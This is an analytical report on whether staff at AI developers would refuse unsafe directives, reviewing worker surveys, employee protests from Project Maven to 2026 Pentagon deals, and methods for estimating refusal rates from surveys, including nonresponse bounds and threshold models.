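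The share who said they had reported to an external body, 29 per cent, is surprisingly high, given that people can lose their jobs for doing so. "External body" could mean anything from a regulator to a professional association, and people may exaggerate what they have done as well as what they would do.

The figures were higher for people who worked in AI. Of these, 59 per cent had seen a potentially harmful decision, and 27 per cent of that group had left as a result, which is 16 per cent of all AI workers in the sample. Miller and Coldicutt do not say how many AI workers there were. If there were 60, about 35 would have seen such a decision and only nine or ten would have left, and the margin of error on the 27 per cent would be about 15 points. The survey is therefore weak evidence that AI workers are more likely to leave than other technology workers.

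Forty-seven per cent of senior managers and executives had experienced a potentially harmful decision, more than twice the rate among junior staff. Seniority itself may explain the gap, since managers attend more of the meetings where such decisions are made, but they have also had longer careers in which to come across one.

### Comparing intentions with past conduct

At first sight, the British answers suggest that people do much less than they say they would. Of the researchers who opposed weapons work, only 1 per cent said they would do nothing, 69 per cent said they would express concern to a superior, and 42 per cent said they would resign or threaten to. Of the British workers, 10 per cent had done nothing, 47 per cent had gone to a manager or human resources, and 18 per cent had left.

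How much to discount stated intentions to resign depends on which scenario is compared with the 18 per cent of British workers who had left. In the weapons scenario, 42 per cent of opponents said they would resign or threaten to, which implies a cut of more than half. The figure for surveillance was 27 per cent, which implies a cut of a third, and the figure for logistics was 17.5 per cent, which implies no cut. Nobody knows which scenario best matches the mixture of addictive apps, job losses and poor testing that the British workers remembered.

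Among the British workers who reported a concern inside or outside the company, 79 per cent said it had been resolved satisfactorily. Workers whose concerns were resolved had no reason to resign over them, even if they had been willing to. The machine-learning researchers, by contrast, had to imagine a decision that their organisation had already taken, and the question did not suggest that the organisation might reverse it. Part of the gap could therefore reflect successful complaints rather than a failure to follow through.

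To measure the intention–behaviour gap properly, researchers would have to ask the same people about similar events before and after they happened. In the British survey, dozens of people said they had left jobs over decisions they thought harmful. Some workers do therefore leave for this reason, but the survey can't show how often staff at an AI developer would.

### Answers from a different workforce

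All three surveys ended before the summer of 2020, and the industry has changed greatly since. Zhang and colleagues discuss the dispute, prominent at the time, over OpenAI's decision to release the text generator GPT-2 in stages for fear of misuse. Their respondents trusted OpenAI more than any other listed company to develop AI in the public interest, giving it 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. OpenAI had moved away from being a nonprofit only in March 2019.

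Since 2019, developers have built far more capable models, which could make employees more willing to refuse, and their staff have more money at stake, which could make them less willing. Recruitment could have either effect, since some people join a developer because they are worried about safety and others because they think the worry is overblown. There is no sound way to adjust a 2019 figure for these factors.

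More recent surveys have targeted employees at AI developers, but on subjects other than refusing unsafe directives. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's 2026 survey is about raising concerns, and Anthropic's staff survey that year was about using the company's models.

The three older surveys also differ in how well they establish who answered. Zhang and colleagues started from lists of published authors, and Aiken and colleagues from LinkedIn profiles that named an employer, so both knew whom they had invited. Miller and Coldicutt say that Ipsos MORI selected people by job role, using a government definition, but they do not say how it checked those roles. But their survey has the largest sample of the three, and it is the only one that asked what people had done after seeing a decision they thought was harmful.

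| Survey | Population | Date | Sample | Question about action | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and Coldicutt | UK technology workers | February–March 2019 | 1,010, of whom 287 had seen a potentially harmful decision | What did you do about it? | 47% of the 287 told a manager or human resources; 18% left; 10% did nothing |
| Zhang and colleagues | Authors at two AI conferences, mostly academics | September–October 2019 | 524 of 3,030 invited (17%); 306 answered about weapons | What would you do if your organisation took up military work you oppose? | For weapons, 31% of the 306 would resign or threaten to; for logistics, 2.5% of 281 |
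| Aiken and colleagues | AI-skilled employees of US companies | March–May 2020 | 160 of about 4,000 invited (4%); 118 in the experiment | What would you do if your employer bid for this defence contract? | 36% would express interest, 24% do nothing and 20% avoid it; few would resign or threaten to |

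## What staff have done when they objected

Employees who have signed petitions, declined work or resigned usually risked something by doing so, so their actions are better evidence of how staff behave than stated intentions are. To compare these episodes, researchers need to know what leaders had decided, what staff did about it, how many took part, what they lost and what happened next.

### Google and the Pentagon in 2018

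Under Project Maven, Google supplied AI that helped the US military analyse drone footage. According to press reports in 2018, nearly 4,000 employees signed an internal petition against the contract and about a dozen resigned over it. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then had about 85,000 employees, so roughly 5 per cent signed and 0.01 per cent left. Most of the signatories almost certainly did not work on Maven, so they were objecting to other people's work, which is easier than refusing a task of one's own.

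Google's leaders defended the Maven contract as non-offensive but did not renew it. They also published a list of AI uses the company would not pursue, including weapons, and dropped a bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract. The effects were limited. Palantir took over Maven, and Lovely notes that the Pentagon has since used Anthropic's AI through it in classified settings. In February 2025, Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles.

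Nine engineers in Google's cloud division went further than the petitioners and refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts, Bloomberg reported in June 2018. A senior executive postponed the feature after hearing their objections. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and the executive may have had other reasons. But this is a documented refusal of a specific task, and none of the later episodes below includes one. The nine were about one in 9,400 employees, yet they had an effect because they were the people managers had asked to do the work.

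### Resistance to OpenAI's board

In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. About 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the directors reinstated him and stepped down. Within five days Altman was returning as chief executive and most of the directors were leaving.

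The board gave in before anyone had to carry out the threat, so nobody knows how many of the 700 would have left. Leaving would have been easier than usual because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Senior executives had also signed, and employees whose careers depended on those executives may have found it harder to refuse than to sign. Some signatures could therefore reflect preference falsification. Nine people who had co-written a paper on interpreting how AI models work internally were still at OpenAI, and only five of them appeared on the list of signatories. That sample is too small to show that researchers in that field were less willing to sign.

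Staff used their leverage against the directors, whose job was to oversee the chief executive. The board had not accused Altman of releasing an unsafe model, so the letter is poor evidence that employees opposed caution. But a board that dismissed a chief executive for ignoring a failed safety test could face the same threat, especially if staff expected the dismissal to reduce the value of their shares.

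### Military contracts in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk unless the company lifted contractual limits on using its AI for domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon applied the label. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", opposing the use of their own companies' models for those purposes. The Google signatories were about 0.5 per cent of Alphabet's roughly 190,000 employees.

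OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It claimed the deal protected the same limits, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Google signed a deal two months later. Signing a letter may have seemed fairly safe, but Google employees knew they could be fired for protesting. In 2024, according to Lovely, the company fired 50 people who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government.

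Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has described trying to stop the Google deal from inside. He thought the company would not care if 100 research engineers resigned, but would care about losing a few people who were very hard to replace. So he focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and one of the leaders of Gemini, its main AI model. In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons.

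Turner first emailed the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud about Google's work for immigration agencies, and got no reply. He then posted a message in an internal discussion channel, calling on Google to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart, and he wrote to them privately. Within a day or two, he and a few friends had about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed Anthropic's limits.

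In March, Dean and other Google employees signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that this added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google, which had already dropped one military contract, Maven, after staff protests. The staff petition against Maven was still affecting negotiations eight years later.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and an internal review body. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner says he never received their assessment. In April more than 600 employees, including Turner, signed another letter, which asked Google's chief executive to refuse classified work.

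Google signed the contract anyway, allowing the Pentagon to use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The contract states that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

Turner organised colleagues, escalated inside the company and then resigned without another job to go to. He knows of one other person who left over the deal, a director of security for Google's Android software. Turner does not describe anyone ordering him to work on the contract, so his account can't show whether he or his colleagues would have refused such an order.

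Turner's account describes an obstacle to collective resignation. If several senior employees agree to leave should the company sign, the chief executive can offer the most senior ones large retention bonuses. If a few accept, the others may conclude that leaving would no longer change anything. This is partly why Turner preferred to rely on one person, but that plan fails if the person decides not to act.

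Turner infers that Dean never threatened to leave, reasoning that such a threat would probably have won at least one binding restriction. The inference is weak, since Dean could have made a threat that failed. Turner also argues that people who signed the 2018 pledge should resign, renounce it or explain how staying is consistent with it. They could answer that selling a general-purpose model to the military is different from helping to build a weapon. Hassabis has said publicly that the world has become more dangerous and that companies need to work with governments. Turner answers that Google could work with governments and still refuse particular uses.

 

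Senior managers had told Turner that leaders shared his concerns and would not sign such a deal. Hassabis has argued that being "at the table" lets him help decide safety questions. Turner replies that this influence produced no binding restrictions. He concedes that it may have prevented something worse, though outsiders can't check this.

DeepMind's UK staff also voted to unionise that spring, which Lovely calls a first for a frontier AI company. Workers cited the Pentagon deal and Israel's war in Gaza. The vote did not stop the deal and was not a refusal to work, but it may make a later joint stoppage easier to organise.

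### What a signature on "Pacing the Frontier" means

On 28 July 2026, employees of several developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. A copy of the public list made that day shows 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 (24 per cent) signed anonymously (akrolsmir, 2026).

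| Employer | Signatories | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison, and later rose to 1,386.

These signatories should not be counted as resisting their employers. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* records that OpenAI and Anthropic, which employed 863 of the 1,134 signatories (76 per cent), endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum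 grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow development.

The statement's signatories also disagreed with one another, as The Decoder points out. One Anthropic employee called the industry's course "insane and suicidal", while another did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. An OpenAI employee wanted the United States to keep its lead, and a colleague feared any path without a negotiated slowdown soon.

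The people on the list also acted differently from one another afterwards. Amodei runs Anthropic, and Nicholas Joseph leads the first stage of training for its models. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, and OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang in October. Joseph's role may well be critical, but someone can want the option of a slowdown and still train models until one is agreed.

The list also does not set an upper limit on how many people would refuse. Suppose frontier developers have 15,000 employees, and that 20 per cent of the 1,386 signatories and 5 per cent of everyone else would refuse a particular directive. About 277 signatories and 681 others would refuse, so 71 per cent of the refusers would not be on the list.

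Wang's guess that signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of frontier staff depends on who counts as frontier staff. If Google DeepMind has 6,000 employees and Google as a whole has 190,000, the 191 Google signatories equal about 3 per cent of DeepMind's staff or 0.1 per cent of Google's. Some signatories worked outside model development, including a security executive at Google Cloud and an engineer in Meta's virtual-reality division. Counting their signatures but leaving their departments out of the staff total would make the share too high.

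The 267 anonymous signatures are harder to interpret. Some signatories may have feared their managers, even at companies that endorsed the statement, and others may have wanted to avoid publicity. In an earlier letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic criticised the confidentiality agreements that stopped them from voicing concerns. The Hill reports that six of them (46 per cent) stayed anonymous. People may hide their names more often when they criticise employers directly, but 13 signatories are too few to show this.

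### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so he gave up equity, which signing the statement had not required. One forum writer said his departure prompted Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic and stayed there, to make a public statement. No evidence links the resignation to a change in a particular decision.

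The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff formed in the same month. Joining such a group would count as active resistance only if its members tried to stop or reverse a particular decision.

### Comparing the episodes

| Episode | What staff did | How many | Known cost | Leaders' position | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Signed a petition; some resigned | Nearly 4,000 (5%); about 12 resigned | Jobs of those who resigned | Defended the contract | Google did not renew it |
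| Air gap, 2018 | Refused a task | 9 | None reported | Wanted the feature | Google postponed it |
| OpenAI board, 2023 | Threatened to resign together | About 700 (90%) | None, as nobody had to leave | Executives joined in; the board was the target | Altman returned |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Signed an open letter | Nearly 1,000 at Google (0.5%); over 100 at OpenAI | None reported | Pursued Pentagon deals | Both companies signed deals |
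| Google's classified work, 2026 | Signed a letter; some resigned | Over 600 (0.3%); 2 known resignations | Jobs of those who resigned | Pursued the deal | Google signed |
| DeepMind UK union, 2026 | Voted to unionise | Share of staff unclear | None reported | Pursued the deal | The deal stood |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Signed a statement | 1,386 (8–10% by one guess) | None reported | Many signed; two companies endorsed it | No slowdown agreement linked to it |
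| Coxon, 2026 | Resigned publicly | 1 | Job and unvested equity | Chief executive had signed the July statement | A colleague spoke out |

Far more employees signed protests than resigned. Over Maven, about one person resigned for every 330 who signed, and over Google's classified work the known figure is one for every 300. By contrast, 42 per cent of the machine-learning researchers who opposed weapons work told Zhang and colleagues that they would resign or threaten to. This comparison exaggerates the gap between what people say they would do and what they do, because the survey option included threats, Google gave way over Maven before more people had to decide whether to resign, and some employees may have left later without saying why. Even so, the 42 per cent figure is not a reliable forecast of resignations.

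The largest share of staff took part when senior executives supported them. That could be because the executives' support made signing safer, because it put pressure on junior staff, or because everyone had the same financial interest in keeping the company together.

The number of staff who objected does not alone explain the outcomes, since nine engineers got a feature postponed while more than 600 signatories failed to stop a contract. Leaders also faced different pressures. In 2018 Google could drop Maven and lose only some business. In 2026 the Pentagon had just penalised Anthropic for refusing, so Google could have lost much more by agreeing with its staff. Several of the episodes also involve the same company and the same customer, so they are a poor basis for a general success rate.

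### What the public record leaves out

Objections that succeed inside a company may never become public, since an engineer who persuades her manager to repeat a safety test has no reason to tell a newspaper. Waging Nonviolence makes the same point about politics, where efforts to change an institution from within are harder to observe than resignations and perhaps more common.

One partial exception is Google's withdrawal, reported by Bloomberg, from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms in February 2026. Google officially blamed a lack of resources, but records that Bloomberg saw referred to an internal ethics review. Without those records, outsiders would have had no reason to think that ethical concerns might have changed the decision.

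Leaving out private successes makes objecting look less effective than it is. Suppose 100 employees raise concerns privately and managers change course in 45 cases. Of the other 55 employees, ten go public and one of them succeeds. The success rate among public cases would be 10 per cent, although 46 of the 100 objections worked. The British survey of technology workers provides some evidence of this, since 79 per cent of those who reported a concern said it had been resolved satisfactorily.

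The known cases also leave out quiet refusals and most people who had doubts but complied. Newspapers rarely cover a petition with only 12 signatures, so anyone judging by the known petitions would overestimate how many colleagues an organiser can expect to recruit.

Departures are easier to count but hard to attribute to one cause. Turner had already begun to think he might do better safety work elsewhere, and he believes he would have stayed only a few more months if Google had not signed the deal. The deal therefore affected the timing of his departure more clearly than his decision to leave. Other people may cite principle for a move they wanted to make anyway, or leave on principle and keep quiet about it to protect their careers.

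Much of the detail also comes from the people who objected. Turner avoided quoting private conversations without permission and warns that readers can't verify his descriptions of those conversations. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 dispute the company's account.

Finally, some people appear in several counts. Turner organised the petition to Dean and also signed the legal brief and the April letter. Adding up the signatures from every Google letter would count him and others more than once.

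### Evidence from democratic backsliding

Research on politics covers more cases. *Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding* (Pinckney and Trilling, 2025), a study of eroding democracies, found that noncooperation by insiders coincided with success more often than verbal protest did (67 per cent compared with 33 per cent).

Those percentages come from a forum writer's summary of an earlier version, from 2024. According to the same summary, verbal or physical protest made up 57 per cent of the 293 tactics in the data, so the most common response was also among the least successful.

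That leaves about 126 tactics of other kinds. If 30 of them were noncooperation, the 67 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, and a larger one if several came from the same country. The figures are also only correlations.

The study also found that when campaigners tried to win insiders over mainly through quiet outreach, the institution moved towards democracy about 39 per cent of the time. Campaigns that relied mainly on pressure did worse than no campaign at all. Campaigners may turn to pressure in the hardest cases, so this need not mean that pressure backfires. Turner's private approaches to senior colleagues resembled quiet outreach, and they did not stop the deal.

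Refusals also work differently in a company than in a state. An official who refuses to certify a false election result may be the only person who can legally certify the result, whereas an AI developer can often reassign the work or hire someone else. If it can't, a competitor may release a similar model. Protecting a democracy can take years, but a few days' delay by the right people may be enough to stop a release.

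Law firms may be a closer comparison, since they are businesses that depend on skilled staff and can lose government work. Waging Nonviolence reports that after Perkins Coie resisted pressure from the Trump administration, Jenner & Block and WilmerHale also went to court. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 did not spread in the same way. OpenAI and Google both signed deals with the Pentagon, even though employees had asked them to stand with Anthropic.

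## Turning answers into an estimate for one company

Suppose a board wants to know whether its staff would stop the release of a model that had failed a safety test. The calculations below use an invented developer with 2,000 technical staff, and all the figures, including the rates in later steps, are illustrative. Researchers send all the staff a vignette in which the head of research orders them to prepare such a release, and 400 answer. Of these, 120 (30 per cent) say they would refuse.

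### What the missing answers could hide

Nobody knows what the other 1,600 would have said. If none of them would have promised to refuse, the share for the whole technical staff is 120 out of 2,000, or 6 per cent. If all of them would have, it is 1,720 out of 2,000, or 86 per cent. Armstrong and Overton (1977), in *Estimating Nonresponse Bias in Mail Surveys*, give the general formulas. If R is the response rate and Q is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer, then

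lowest possible share = RQ = 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

highest possible share = 1 − R(1 − Q) = 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86

The gap between the two is 1 − R, so it depends only on the response rate. SMARTmania reports that AI Impacts got replies from about a tenth of the people it contacted for a December 2024 survey on AI risk. Without further assumptions, the share of those contacted who hold any given view could be anywhere in a range about 90 percentage points wide.

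The margin of error that surveys usually report is much smaller. For 400 answers it is about 4.5 points, but it assumes that the 400 are a random sample, and people who chose to reply are not. In *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, Horowitz and Manski (1995) compared sampling error with the uncertainty from missing answers in a US employment survey where 18 per cent of answers were missing. The missing answers left a range of 18 points, while sampling error moved each end of it by only about 1 point.

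Knowing the direction of the bias would narrow the range considerably. If we knew that non-respondents were less willing to refuse than respondents, the range would shrink to between 6 and 30 per cent. Armstrong and Overton asked survey experts to predict the direction for items in published mail surveys. Where there was a real bias, the consensus of three experts was right 64 per cent of the time, wrong 4 per cent of the time, and missed the bias in the remaining cases. The experts relied mainly on the idea that people who care about a subject are quicker to answer. That rule is less dependable at an AI developer, because fear can keep people who care about the subject from replying.

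Researchers can also separate missing answers by cause, as *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) does for a study of HIV in Malawi. Suppose a faulty mail filter blocked 400 of the invitations at random. Those 400 people should resemble the rest of the staff, so the researchers can calculate the range from the other 1,600, of whom 1,200 chose not to answer. The range is then 7.5 to 82.5 per cent, only slightly narrower than before, because most of the people who didn't answer chose not to.

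### Weighting, reminders and late answers

Weighting adjusts the result when some groups answer more readily than others. Suppose the company's staff list shows the following:

| Group | Staff | Answered | Said they would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | 200 | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Other technical teams | 1,800 | 300 | 70 (23%) |

Safety teams are a tenth of the staff but a quarter of the respondents. Weighting each group by its share of the staff gives 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 23.3, or 26 per cent. This assumes that within each group, the people who answered resemble those who didn't. Horowitz and Manski point out that this assumption can't be tested with the survey's own data. Using weights to treat non-response as random is standard practice, but *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) calls it implausible in voluntary surveys.

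Readers can check a weighted figure by working out what it implies about the people who did not answer, and whether that is believable. If 26 per cent of 2,000 employees would say they would refuse, that is 520 people. The survey found 120 of them, so the other 400 must be among the 1,600 who did not answer, or 25 per cent of that group. In the employment survey, the official weights implied that 87 per cent of non-respondents had jobs, compared with 78 per cent of respondents, although other research had found lower employment among people who dropped out.

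Weighting by several characteristics at once requires knowing how many people have each combination of them. A company might reveal how many people work in each team and how many are senior, but not how many senior people each team has. *Bounding MrP* (2026) recommends calculating the result for every set of group sizes that fits the known totals and reporting the whole range. In its two applications, to Swiss referendums and US opinion on same-sex marriage, the range was narrow. But the range covers only uncertainty about group sizes, not the possibility that engineers who don't answer differ from those who do.

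Reminders narrow the range without any assumption, because every 100 extra answers from this company reduce it by 5 points. They also let researchers compare early and late respondents. Suppose 85 of the 250 people who answer before the reminder would refuse (34 per cent), compared with 35 of the 150 who answer after it (23 per cent). If people who never answer resemble those who needed a reminder, the estimate for all staff is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 23.3, or about 25 per cent.

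A bolder method is to extrapolate the trend from early to late respondents. Armstrong and Overton draw a line through the early and late averages and read off the value for the last person to answer, about 19 per cent here. Applying that value to the non-respondents gives 21 or 22 per cent overall. Extending the line to the middle of the non-respondents gives minus 23 per cent, which is impossible, because four-fifths of the staff are missing and the line has to run much too far beyond the data.

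In the old mail surveys that Armstrong and Overton examined, the trend across the first two batches of replies correctly predicted the direction of bias for 89 per cent of the biased items. But they mostly checked those predictions against a third batch of replies, and people who answer a third letter may not resemble people who never answer. *When do nonresponse follow-ups improve or reduce data quality?* adds that comparing early and late respondents mixes people who were hard to reach with people who were reluctant. For example, an engineer who was on holiday and one who hesitated for two weeks because she was worried about her job could reply on the same day.

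The best remedy is to put much more effort into getting answers from a small random sample. Armstrong and Overton mention a researcher who followed up 9 per cent of his non-respondents and got answers from 95 per cent of them. An anonymous survey keeps no list of non-respondents to follow up, but researchers can choose 150 of the 2,000 staff at random before it starts, then offer them paid time and a choice of interview or questionnaire. If 120 of the 150 answer and 30 of those would refuse, then between 20 and 40 per cent of the sample would refuse, or about 14 to 48 per cent of all staff after allowing for sampling error. The 400 answers from volunteers leave a much wider range of 6 to 86 per cent.

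### From stated refusal to conduct

The next step is to estimate how many would act as they said. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that 30 per cent of all 2,000 would say they would refuse. Some of them won't, as the experiments on obedience suggest, and a few people who said they would comply will refuse after all. The overall rate is

P(acts) = P(acts | said yes) × P(yes) + P(acts | said no) × P(no)

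If 30 per cent of those who said yes refuse when the order comes, and 3 per cent of those who said no do, then

P(acts) = 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.03 × 0.70 = 0.111

In a company of 2,000, that is 180 of the 600 who said yes and 42 of the 1,400 who said no. The total is 222 people, or about 11 per cent of the company, compared with the 30 per cent who said yes.

No study has measured either conditional rate among AI staff. The table shows the result for other plausible values, keeping the share who say they would refuse at 30 per cent.

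| Of those who said yes, share who refuse | 1% of those who said no refuse | 3% of them refuse | 15% of them refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7% | 5.1% | 13.5% |
| 30% | 9.7% | 11.1% | 19.5% |
| 60% | 18.7% | 20.1% | 28.5% |
| 80% | 24.7% | 26.1% | 34.5% |

The highest estimate is more than nine times the lowest. It exceeds 30 per cent, the share of staff who said they would refuse, because people who said no could refuse anyway. Researchers have studied broken promises to refuse much more than unexpected refusals, but the rate of unexpected refusals affects this company's estimate more. Because 70 per cent of staff said no, adding 10 points to that rate raises the estimate by 7 points, while adding 10 points to the rate of kept promises raises it by only 3.

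If we also allow for the missing answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.5 per cent (if 6 per cent would say yes and the lowest rates apply) to 71 per cent (if 86 per cent would say yes and the highest rates apply). Doubling the number of volunteers would do little to reduce the uncertainty about how people would act. Following respondents up after a real disputed order would reduce it more, though slowly. If 40 people who had said yes later received such an order and 12 refused, the estimated refusal rate for that group would be 30 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 points.

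### Ten specialists

A refusal rate for 2,000 people doesn't show whether the release would stop. Suppose ten specialists can load the model onto the servers, and the task needs eight of them. Three refusals are then enough to block it. If each specialist refuses with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a block is

P(block) = 1 − [(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ + 45p²(1 − p)⁸]

The terms in the square brackets are the chances of zero, one and two refusals. At p = 0.30 they are 2.8, 12.1 and 23.3 per cent, which leaves a 62 per cent chance of a block. At p = 0.11 the chance of a block is about 9 per cent. Correcting for conduct therefore cuts the refusal rate to a little over a third of its original value, and the chance of a block to about a seventh. Across the rates in the table, the chance of a block ranges from below 1 per cent to 73 per cent.

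The number of people needed for the task matters as much. If better AI tools let any five of the ten do the work, blocking it would take six refusals. At an 11 per cent refusal rate, the chance of that would fall below one in 3,000.

Independence is the weakest assumption here, because the ten specialists read the same memos. Suppose there is a 63 per cent chance that a memo convinces all of them that the test was flawed, so that nobody refuses, and that otherwise each refuses with probability 0.30. The average refusal rate is still 0.37 × 0.30, or 11 per cent, but the chance of a block is 0.37 × 62 per cent, or 23 per cent, instead of the 9 per cent expected if they decided independently. Shared influences can also make a block less likely. If the specialists share a mood, and it is equally likely to be one where none refuses or one where each refuses with probability 0.60, the average refusal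 rate is 30 per cent and the chance of a block is 49 per cent instead of 62 per cent.

### When one refusal leads to another

Employees also react to each other. Within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, safety researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke publicly about their own fears. The Irish Times quotes an Anthropic employee who wrote in a group chat that Coxon had only said "what we've all been saying". Some staff are trying to coordinate refusals in advance. Fortune (2026) reports that the campaign behind the union bid at Google DeepMind includes "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini, and that the workers want an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

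Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, describes each person by a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. He imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone else, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

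If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one participant. The two crowds differ only in one person's threshold, yet a newspaper would describe the original crowd as radicals and the new one as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

In general, if F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share who have joined by time t, then

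r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

The process stops when everyone whose threshold has been met has joined. The average threshold isn't enough to predict how many people that will be. In another of Granovetter's examples, 100 people have normally distributed thresholds with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is just below 12.2, about six people join, but if it is just above 12.2, nearly everyone does.

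Chance also affects how many people act. Granovetter supposes that crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. In 37 per cent of these crowds, nobody is willing to start a riot. In another 14 per cent, one person starts but nobody is willing to join a single rioter. About half of the crowds therefore produce one rioter or none. Similarly, two developers with equally worried staff could respond very differently to the same order.

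The model works the same way for a team of ten specialists. Suppose one would refuse alone, another would refuse once one colleague had, a third would refuse once two had, and the other seven never would. All three would refuse, and the release would stop. If the second specialist instead needed two colleagues to go first, only one person would refuse and the release would go ahead. In both cases, one specialist in ten would answer yes to "Would you refuse if nobody else did?" The survey question therefore has to be "How many colleagues would have to refuse before you did?" The answers should run from none to all nine, with an option for people who would not refuse even then.

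A minimum cell size would normally stop researchers from publishing ten people's thresholds, but they can estimate the chance of a block from the whole sample. Suppose 10 per cent of the 400 respondents would refuse alone, 15 per cent would refuse after one colleague had, 15 per cent would refuse after two had, and the rest would need more or would never refuse. The 10 per cent is lower than the original 30 because some people had pictured colleagues refusing with them. The chance of at least three refusals among ten people drawn at random from such a workforce is about 55 per cent. Counting only those who would refuse alone gives 7 per cent.

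These thresholds are self-reported. If half of those who claim they would refuse alone would instead wait for a colleague, the chance falls from 55 to 35 per cent, mostly because more teams have nobody willing to refuse first. Granovetter warns that thresholds are hard to measure before people act and that they change with the situation. He expects teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it. Similarly, an engineer on a work visa might wait for more colleagues than a citizen would.

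Colleagues also have to know about a refusal before they can follow it. If a manager quietly moves the first refuser to another project, an employee who would have refused next may never find out. People may also give more weight to friends than to strangers. In one of Granovetter's examples, a person will join once half the crowd has acted. Only 48 of 100 have, but he joins because he counts friends double and 15 of his 20 friends are among the 48. Researchers should therefore ask respondents whose refusal would matter to them and how they would hear about it. Organisers already try to make such numbers visible. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) describes a Meta employee in London who told colleagues that 500 sign-ups would be enough to gain recognition as a union.

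### How leaders and staff could misuse the results

Answers about thresholds would be especially useful to a leader who wanted to prevent refusals. In the team of ten, transferring the one specialist who would refuse even if nobody else did would stop all three refusals. A leader who couldn't identify likely refusers could still use published results to avoid hiring from the kinds of team where refusal was common. If this cut the refusal rate among the specialists from 11 to 5.5 per cent, and they decided independently, the chance of a block would fall from about 9 to 1.5 per cent.

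No public evidence shows a developer using survey answers in this way. Koch and two co-authors (2026) argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI has policed its safety staff rather than its own behaviour. They note that it dismissed the three researchers two days after signing an accord that committed it to work with outside evaluators. However, the reasons for the dismissals are disputed, and neither side's account involves a survey. Companies may also be able to identify likely refusers without a survey. Bansal reports that more than 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against a programme that records their computer use to train AI models. The stated purpose isn't screening, but an employer with such records could search them for signs of dissent.

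A low estimate can be misused even if nobody can trace the answers. Leaders who learn that only 11 per cent of employees would refuse may give an order they would otherwise have expected to fail. A board that sees a high estimate could decide that it doesn't need outside safety checks because its engineers will speak up.

Staff can misuse a survey too. Suppose 60 of the 280 respondents who would comply say they would refuse, hoping to deter the release. The share who say they would refuse rises from 30 to 45 per cent. If the leaders then drop the order, nobody will find out what staff would have done. Employees who want a profitable model released could also exaggerate their readiness to resist a decision to withhold it. Staff have less reason to bluff if the survey asks about several invented orders rather than one the company is considering.

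Publishing honest results can also change how staff behave. If a report shows that 40 per cent of staff would refuse once one or two colleagues had, people who thought they were alone may become more willing to refuse. A second survey would then measure a workforce that the first had helped to change.

### Judging a published estimate

Suppose a newspaper runs the headline "Almost a third of AI engineers would refuse unsafe orders", based on the 120 people in the example. A careful reader would first look for the scenario. Unless the article describes the order, who gave it and the consequences of refusing, the reader can't tell which orders the figure covers. The population matters just as much, because these respondents were technical staff at one company, and their answers are weak evidence about AI engineers in general.

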